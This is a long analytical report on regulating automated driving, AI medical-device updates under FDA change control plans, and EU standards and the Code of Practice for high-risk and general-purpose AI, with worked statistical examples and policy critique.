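UN Regulation 157 works because motorway traffic is simple enough to describe in three scenarios. City traffic is too complex for that, and the UN took a different approach for automated driving in general. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted two closely related texts, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a UN Regulation that binds the countries that apply it, probably including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, in which each country decides whether to put it into national law (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference).

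The binding regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

The new rules keep the competent and careful human driver as the benchmark but give no reaction time or braking rate. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, leaves manufacturers to explain how they define this driver and apply the definition, and it favors no single method. One company might use a simulated driver and another crash statistics. This flexibility makes the rules usable on city streets, where nobody could write a formula for every encounter, but it also makes two approved cars harder to compare and gives a company some freedom to choose a benchmark that suits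 its product.

The approval authority is supposed to check that choice. According to Inside Global Tech, the manufacturer must submit a safety case, which the authority or a designated assessor reviews. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which sets out the procedures and responsibilities for finding and handling risks from design to scrapping. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this system must undergo periodic internal and external audits. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release and whether anyone has ever done so.

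Tests support the safety case but do not replace it. Manufacturers are to test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Regulators audit the analysis behind the choice of scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, and they can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the rules also cover the credibility of the test methods. For example, if a simulator gives wet roads too much grip, even a million simulated kilometres are weak evidence of safety.

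After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars in service and report significant safety events to the authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the rules told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The regulation is therefore closer to a process standard than Regulation 157 is and, like other process standards, it cannot guarantee a good product. Regulation 157 had already combined the two approaches to some extent, because it also has authorities audit the manufacturer's documents and make spot checks.

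The forum already expects at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

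### Waymo and the closed freeway

In November 2026, several driverless cars run by the American robotaxi company Waymo drove into a construction closure on a California freeway. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

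Roadworks and police cars are well-known hazards. UN Regulation 157, which does not apply in California, lists road construction and enforcement vehicles as examples of events that are very likely to happen. Under that regulation the system responds by asking the driver to take over, which a car with nobody at the wheel cannot do. The cars needed to recognise this closure and respond correctly, and a longer list of scenarios would probably not have helped much, since any reasonable list would already include this one.

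The quickest remedy was to shrink the operational design domain. Waymo's cars were kept off only the roads where they had failed, and continued to run on city streets, where they still gave more than half a million rides a week. Repairs took longer. By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

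Federal guidance moves more slowly still. In July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, had asked for comments on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, with work zones as one possible chapter (GlobalAutoRegs). The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) had also invited comments on the UN template to help the agency decide on the American position. Neither step put a binding federal rule in place before the closure.

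Waymo's overall record looks much better than the episode suggests. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reports. This is relevant evidence for a regulator deciding whether to allow the service at all.

A car's average safety record can still hide a scenario that the car handles badly. The cars that entered the closure injured nobody, so an injury count would miss that failure. Rare dangers may also be missing from the count. A fault that causes a fatal crash once every 500 million miles on average would have a 58% chance of causing none in 270 million miles. A regulator who looked only at scenarios could also make a mistake, by banning a car that fails one test but prevents many ordinary crashes. Averages measure overall safety and scenario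 tests measure how a car handles specific dangers, and California's partial ban fits both kinds of evidence fairly well.

### Can a list of scenarios ever be complete?

Simulation almost certainly cannot cover every possible traffic scenario. Ten conditions with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, and real traffic has far more than ten conditions. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, accept this limit and concentrate on how to describe scenarios with a manageable number of parameters. Every simplification leaves something out. The cut-in formula, for example, leaves out the driver who brakes while pulling in.

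Hodge and colleagues built a program to search for hazardous driving scenarios. One language model writes difficult scenarios and another criticises them. A simulator runs the improved versions, and the program then either varies the ones that caused trouble or tries something new. It found more hazards than the simpler methods they compared it with, and it runs on a laptop. But the search is limited to what the simulator's builders included. If they left out patrol cars that block a road, the search can't show how the automated car responds to them.

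The usual reply is that monitoring cars in service fills the gaps. The UN regulation and UL 4600 both rely on this monitoring. Automated cars have an advantage over human drivers here, because one car's mistake can lead to a correction in every other car in the fleet. A fleet as busy as Waymo's also encounters unusual situations quickly.

Monitoring, however, cannot protect the people in or around the first car to meet a hazard. The company may also miss a hazard that causes no crash, because a car that passes a closure unharmed may look like a success in the data. Shared software spreads faults as well as corrections, so hundreds of cars can make the same mistake on the same morning. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists candidate amendments to the UN rules from October 2026, including a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

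One manufacturer's lessons do not automatically reach other manufacturers, or the authorities in other countries that accept the same approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a partial solution for motorway systems, which the international carmakers' association OICA proposed in April 2026. Manufacturers would report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle, which would have 14 days to enter information about the remedy in a database shared with other approval authorities.

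## Medical devices, where future software changes are approved in advance

American makers of medical devices generally have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, much as carmakers must report new sensors under UN Regulation 157. This can discourage makers of AI software from improving it, because each retraining may need a new application. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews this plan together with the original product, and the maker can then make the changes without applying again.

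### The law and the guidance

Congress gave plans for future changes a legal basis on 29 December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change needs no new application if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot rely on them to meet that standard later. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes.

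Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. Section 515C allows only the version from before the planned changes to serve as a predicate. Otherwise, the FDA could end up judging successive devices against changes it had never examined one by one.

The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency issued the current edition on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance is not binding, and makers may propose another approach that satisfies the law. It divides a plan into three parts:

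- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. It also specifies whether software or people will install the change, and whether every device will receive it.
- The modification protocol explains where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update.
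- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Typical changes are retraining on more data from the same kind of patient or accepting images from additional scanners. The device has to stay within its intended use. The plan is therefore "not blanket permission" for a device to learn by itself or for a maker to replace the model at will, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* puts it.

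### Retraining a patient monitor

The FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical intensive care monitor that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the monitor still detects nearly as many real episodes as the original did. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of up to 3 percentage points.

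Statisticians call this tolerance a non-inferiority margin. The maker has to show that a loss of more than 3 points is unlikely, so a small estimated loss is not enough. Suppose the maker tests both versions on 1,000 recorded episodes. The original detects 900, the retrained version detects 895, and they disagree about 55. The estimated loss is half a point, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2.0 to +1.0 points. The whole interval is above −3, so the new version passes. With 200 episodes and the same percentages, the interval would run from −3.7 to +2.7, and the new version would fail because the maker had too little data to rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

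The FDA expects makers to compare a new version of a device with both the original and the version just before it. The comparison with the original prevents performance from declining gradually over many updates. If each version only had to stay within 3 percentage points of the previous one, five updates could lower the detection rate from 90% to 75%.

What the maker has to do next depends on the result:

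| Result of the retraining | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| False alarms fall and detection stays within the margin | Record the change, update the labelling and tell users; no new application |
| Detection fails the test and the maker cannot resolve the failure | Record the failure and do not release the new version |
| The model can now also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to claim this | Apply to the FDA, because the plan included neither the claim nor a test for it |
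| The change is in the plan, but the maker cannot follow the protocol | In most cases, apply to the FDA |

The third result applies even though the monitor has gained an ability and lost nothing, because doctors would act on the early warnings, and the maker and the FDA have not agreed how to check whether those warnings are right. For the fourth, the FDA gives the example of ventilator software whose maker had to grade the retrained model against a different reference standard (the source of correct answers) from the one in its protocol.

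If a maker releases a significant change outside its plan without a new application, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seek its seizure or a court injunction.

### An update to lung-scan software

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under a plan. Fibresolve, from the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). When those details are missing, the system uses the first version.

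The protocol set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. The update also had to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 37 of the 83 and the old one 34, a gain of 3.6 points with a confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The new version also correctly cleared slightly more of the patients without the disease, who had other lung diseases. The update was well within the margin, although the improvement could be due to chance.

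Some of the study's authors work for IMVARIA, and the margin was generous for a device that originally detected 41% of cases. The choice of patients matters more for later updates, because the company tested the new version on the same 300 patients it had used to validate the first. Their records came from registries and trials that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018. Reusing them keeps the comparison clean, since only the software differs. But a company that tested a third and fourth version on them could end up selecting changes that suit those 300 people, and the results may not hold for patients in 2026. The FDA asks makers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that tests reflect current patients and care.

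### When a language model grades the update

Clinical notes can be good or bad in many ways, not just right or wrong like a fibrosis diagnosis, so the maker of a program that drafts them may use a large language model as a judge to choose between versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance requires justified reference standards and separate test data but sets no threshold for validating such a judge. If the same judge both selects and grades an update, the winning version may be the one that best fits the judge's biases.

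In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. In it, the agency suggests that makers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, and asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system. It does not specify what evidence a judge-selected change needs. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such change. That would restore a human check but lose some of the speed that makes the plans attractive.

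### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, 2026). Of the 794 devices they found, 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (reported by Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and concluded that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified.

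Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans that the FDA had cleared in 2025. The total of 50 is more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years across all specialties. Poor records may explain part of the gap. The radiology review had found 34 devices with plans by April 2026, and for 9 of them the FDA's database did not match its summary of the device. By any of these counts, fewer than a fifth of new AI devices have a plan.

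The published descriptions vary in quality. Dabek and colleagues checked for a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four in 72% of cases. The radiology review scored its 34 devices on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. The scores averaged 5 and ranged from 0 to 8. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining.

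These scores are for public documents, and a maker may have given the FDA details that it withheld from the public as trade secrets. But a hospital choosing between two devices can see only the public version.

### The European rule

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the United States leaves such rules to agencies for each sector, whereas the EU's general AI Act includes a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning after its release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

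The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. This leaves it unclear whether a provider could write only that it will retrain the model every month on new hospital data, without adding tests and pass marks. An American maker can work from the FDA's guidance and its hypothetical examples, and can ask the agency to comment on a draft plan before applying.

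European device makers must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on changes and no exact equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". An update that the AI Act exempts could therefore still need a new assessment under device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell devices whose model never changes. The reform would add change control plans to device law. Other countries may follow, because in August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans (RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

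### Bounds in place of a larger margin

Suppose the FDA would accept a detection rate of no less than 87% from the intensive-care monitor. It could require 95% at approval, leaving an eight-point margin to allow for later decline. If it instead approves a plan for future software changes, the maker can sell the 90% monitor now but must show after each retraining that it still detects more than 87%. Patients can then use the monitor sooner, without the FDA having to forecast how far performance might slip.

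The eight points, however, would also absorb a decline that nobody noticed. The test in the plan normally takes place only when the maker changes the software. Suppose a hospital starts giving its patients a new drug that slows the heart. The model learned from patients who did not take the drug, so it now misses more episodes, although the software has not changed since approval. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* lists changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement among the things that gradually make a fixed model less accurate. It also notes that a plan can include only changes the maker foresees when applying, and that foreseeing them is often difficult for the most innovative devices.

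Supporters of the plans can reply that makers should monitor their devices in use. The FDA expects this, and it suggests that a plan can name drift in the data as a trigger for retraining and set criteria for returning to an earlier version. Once the maker of the monitor notices the new drug's effect, such a plan lets it retrain the model on data from recent patients, run the agreed tests and release the correction without a new application. Paulsen, of the FDA, quotes a 2024 passage in which agency officials wrote that AI performance should be monitored where it is used. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that draft FDA guidance from 2025 also discusses plans for detecting drift after approval.

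The reply is sound in principle, but a slow decline is hard to see. If a hospital has ten episodes a month, a fall in detection from 90% to 80% means two missed episodes instead of one, which could easily be chance. A maker that pooled data from fifty such hospitals would see 50 misses become 100, but the total would hide a problem at a single hospital. The FDA's database of adverse events does not help much, because gradual decline is not a reportable event (*AEGIS*).

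The correct diagnosis can also take months to establish. In the Fibresolve patients, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, so a company checking the software against final diagnoses might not learn of a decline in accuracy until about seven months after it began. The company could detect changes in the scans much sooner, but such changes do not always make the software less accurate.

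Retraining under the plan will not correct misuse, such as when a hospital moves the intensive-care monitor to an ordinary ward and nurses there treat a silent alarm as proof that a patient is stable. The maker can warn the hospital or improve the monitor's instructions, but to sell the monitor for ordinary wards, it will probably have to apply to the FDA again.

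## European standards for high-risk AI systems and how they are revised

Besides medical devices, the EU's AI Act covers AI used in areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, which it classes as high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, would be a high-risk system in Europe. Legislators wrote the duties for such systems in general terms and left the technical detail to European standards.

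### From Article 17 to a cited standard

Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, to run a quality management system. The provider needs written procedures for testing, handling data, changing the AI system and monitoring it after sale, among other things. The article does not specify how often to test or who may approve a change.

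Since 1985, the EU has set essential requirements in law and left the details to harmonised standards, which recognised private organisations write. Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. An FAQ from the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

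The standard for Article 17, EN 18286, was the first to complete the whole procedure:

| Step | What happens | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for a standard and names the legal duties it should cover | 2023, amended in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 write the text | Until autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments on the draft | Draft dated October 2025 |
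| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, then publish it | 12 July 2026 |
| Review and citation | The Commission checks the text against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The date of the vote comes from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that includes part of the draft. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives the dates of adoption and citation.

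In a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that its officials attend JTC 21's meetings but neither vote nor draft standards. According to the reply, about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product instead of for the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 can hardly meet the last criterion, since its draft has clauses on both competence and resources. But Article 17 regulates the company, so a standard for it has to set requirements for the company too.

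Citation creates the presumption of conformity. Suppose a national authority doubts that the seller of the ranking program controls its software changes properly. If the seller follows a cited standard for this, the authority has to prove that the seller has broken the law. If it doesn't, the seller has to show that its own procedures are good enough. The presumption extends only to the duties that the standard covers, which an annex lists. For example, a seller that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its training data meet the Act's requirements.

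Even for Article 17, the protection is less certain than the citation suggests. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission said the presumption covers Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but not Article 17. In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, the Commission treated Article 17 as a duty for which a standard can create the presumption.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own products before selling them. A notified body, an independent certifier that a national government has designated for the task, has to take part only in some cases:

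| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list | The provider |
| Biometric systems on the list, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied cited standards or specifications issued by the Commission; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

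The seller of the ranking program therefore checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is first-party work. National authorities can investigate the program later, but no outsider has to examine it before employers start using it.

For biometric systems, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can run its own tests. It then audits the provider periodically. Certificates last at most four years, or five for AI in regulated products, after which the provider needs a new assessment.

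Standards thus affect both who checks an AI system and what they check. Once the Commission has cited standards for all the technical requirements, a maker of face recognition software can follow them and avoid assessment by a notified body. Following EN 18286 alone is not enough, because the maker must follow standards that cover the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15.

### Misuse, remaining risk and change

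EN 18286 is a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 equates quality with compliance with the Act. A separate draft standard, prEN 18228 on risk management, covers how a provider should decide whether a system is safe enough. CEN and CENELEC submitted prEN 18228 for public enquiry in mid-2026, and the Commission cannot cite it until they finish it.

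The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider identifies hazards and the scenarios in which they could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduces the risk. The provider then judges whether the remaining (residual) risk is acceptable, first for each hazard and then for the whole system. For the ranking program, a hazard might be training data from companies that rarely hired people over fifty. In one scenario, a hospital uses the program to recruit nurses, and it ranks a qualified 55-year-old near the bottom.

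Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means deliberate or accidental use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This probably covers the employers' use of the ranking program to choose whom to dismiss, since a tool that ranks applicants can obviously rank employees too. The seller would have to assess that risk before the first sale.

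After the sale, the provider must collect and review information about the system and act on it. The draft EN 18286 adds clauses on post-market monitoring, changes to systems and the reporting of serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a severe and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. A slow decline in the ranking program's accuracy would probably not qualify unless it amounted to discrimination, so the provider's own monitoring would have to detect it. The provider's procedures must also cover changes to the system, including those that Article 43(4) exempts from a new assessment.

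### Each provider sets its own limit

The draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but sets no acceptable level of risk. Suppose one company decides that its ranking program may wrongly reject up to 5% of qualified applicants, and measures a rate of 4.8%. A competitor sets its limit at 2% and measures 3%. The first company can release its program and the second cannot, although both followed the process and the second program has the lower error rate.

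A provider has less freedom here than under NIST's framework. The provider must write down its criteria, and an annex to the draft covers the evidence for them. The provider must also take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as what people in the field generally accept as good practice. According to a note in the draft, this does not necessarily include experimental research. Companies therefore do not have to adopt unproven methods. But many methods for testing AI are new, so a provider could ignore a recent test that reveals a serious flaw until the method becomes common practice.

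Neither standard requires a numerical safety margin. The company with the 4.8% rate is only 0.2 points below its limit, and a small change in the applicants could push it over. A cautious company could choose to aim for 3%. The drafts also have no clause on forecasting how models, users or surroundings will change. Providers look ahead mainly by considering foreseeable misuse, and they have to revise their assessments as new information arrives.

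The draft omits a numerical limit for good reason. It covers systems as different as exam marking and border control, and it treats discrimination and physical injury as risks within the same process. Dutch law can use one limit for everyone behind a dike because it counts one kind of harm, death in a flood. No single figure could cover all high-risk AI, but sector regulators or later standards could still set figures for particular uses, such as the highest acceptable rate of false matches in face recognition at a border.

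The Commission may have to address this when it reviews the finished standard, because its checklist rules out arbitrary choices. If officials read that criterion strictly, they could object that two providers can follow the standard and still reach opposite decisions about equally risky systems. Under a looser reading, each provider would only have to justify its decision.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

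Companies could obtain certificates for AI management long before EN 18286 existed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, and audit itself. The company must also explain which of the standard's listed controls it uses and which it leaves out. An outside certifier reviews the documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

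ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements a general standard for management-system certifiers, for example with rules on what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. An accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent. Certifiers had already issued some ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before it appeared.

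The European Commission considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 but decided against it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited fundamental differences in what risk means and what the management system is for. ISO's management standards usually treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. For example, if a program that ranks applicants wrongly rejects some who never find out, its seller may lose nothing, but the applicants are still harmed. The draft standard prEN 18228 expressly excludes risks that organisations themselves face. The two approaches still overlap, because a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has to consider effects on people. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, which should help certified companies reuse their work.

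An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company's management system met the standard, within a stated scope, when the auditors examined it. The auditors check whether the company tests its models and acts on the results, but they do not have to repeat the tests. One certified company could therefore sell a ranking program that wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants, while another sells one that wrongly rejects 20%. If either company replaced its underlying model, the certificate would remain valid as long as the company followed its procedure for changes. A certificate for the developer of a general-purpose model does not establish what the model could help a malicious user do, or how well its safeguards withstand attack.

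The certificate is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether someone at the company is responsible for complaints and whether staff record their decisions. A company without such procedures might not discover that its program was rejecting 20% of qualified applicants. To learn the rate itself, a buyer would need test results.

### Revising a standard

Committees normally review ISO and CEN standards at least every five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw them. On that schedule, ISO/IEC 42001 is due for its first review by the end of 2028 and EN 18286 by 2031. A committee can start a review sooner if it sees a need.

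The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, and the presumption of conformity stays with that edition until the Commission cites a newer one. Texas instead tied its legal defence to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. The European method keeps a public authority in control of each change, but adds another review before an improved standard has legal effect.

If the European Parliament or a member state considers a cited standard defective, it can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. Withdrawal stops companies from relying on the standard but does not provide a replacement.

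CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure in October 2025 because JTC 21 had fallen so far behind schedule. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can publish it without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are left for the next version, which JTC 21 is to begin preparing immediately after publication. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

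If a hospital pointed out during the enquiry that a clause on monitoring would miss a gradual decline in accuracy, the committee would usually consider the comment before the vote. Under the exception, CEN and CENELEC could publish the flawed clause and the Commission could cite it, allowing companies to rely on it until the Commission cited a corrected edition. The Commission's review reduces this risk because officials can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act. EN 18286 apparently did not use the exception, because CEN's catalogue records a formal vote.

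Starting promptly on a second version could make these standards more responsive than most, but companies would also have to adapt to a new text soon after building their procedures around the first.

### The law waits for its standards

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's scientific service, noted that the high-risk provisions would start to apply after two or three years, depending on the system. For hiring software and other listed uses, the original start date was 2 August 2026. If that date had been kept, the duties would have applied ten weeks before the Commission cited the first standard.

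Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The second recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

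The seller of the ranking program thus has more than a year to adopt EN 18286 before it must comply with Article 17. The delay is easy to defend on practical grounds, because without standards each company would have had to interpret the Act alone, which would have been hardest for small companies.

But applicants go without the protection for another 16 months, and some may go without it for longer. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so every month of delay lets more systems qualify. The exemption could also give companies a reason to keep old models in place, much as European makers of medical devices avoid updates that would need a new assessment.

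A shortage of standards could recur in December 2027 if prEN 18228 or one of the others is still unfinished. The Act allows the Commission to issue its own technical rules, called common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It was considering filling the gaps with guidance, which would help companies but would not create a presumption of conformity.

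### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

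The complaint drew on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that people who write part of the law should work in public.

The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it has been cited. It considered drafts and minutes exempt from the 2024 ruling and argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude experts from companies that provide AI systems, and the committee needs their technical knowledge.

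The Commission responded to the complaint about the balance of interests by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses also take part, and the organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and prEN 18228. The survey answers part of the complaint, but its results are on an internal platform, and the Commission holds no official statistics. Counting members also doesn't reveal who writes most of the text. Some of the "independent" experts may be consultants with industry clients, and outsiders cannot check because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

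In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important issues remained. Her letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains that she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

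The outcome supports the Commission's account of its legal duties but does less to settle the dispute about influence. Influence matters particularly for prEN 18228, because the experts who write it decide how much freedom companies have to set their own limits on risk. An industry expert may favour flexibility for sound technical reasons, or because it suits their employer. If the committee published its experts' affiliations and its minutes, outsiders could at least consider employers' interests when examining the arguments.

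Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Legislators will therefore soon have a chance to change the rules.

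## The EU Code of Practice and its required safety margin

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers that come from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU market. The EU's Code of Practice describes a way to do this. Unlike the draft standards for high-risk systems, the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a safety margin that accounts for future changes.

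### Who has to follow the chapter

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the experts led work on the chapter, whose official text is *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

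Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while any other company has to prove it by different means. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A signatory gets less protection than a company that follows a cited harmonised standard, because the Code does not create a presumption of conformity.

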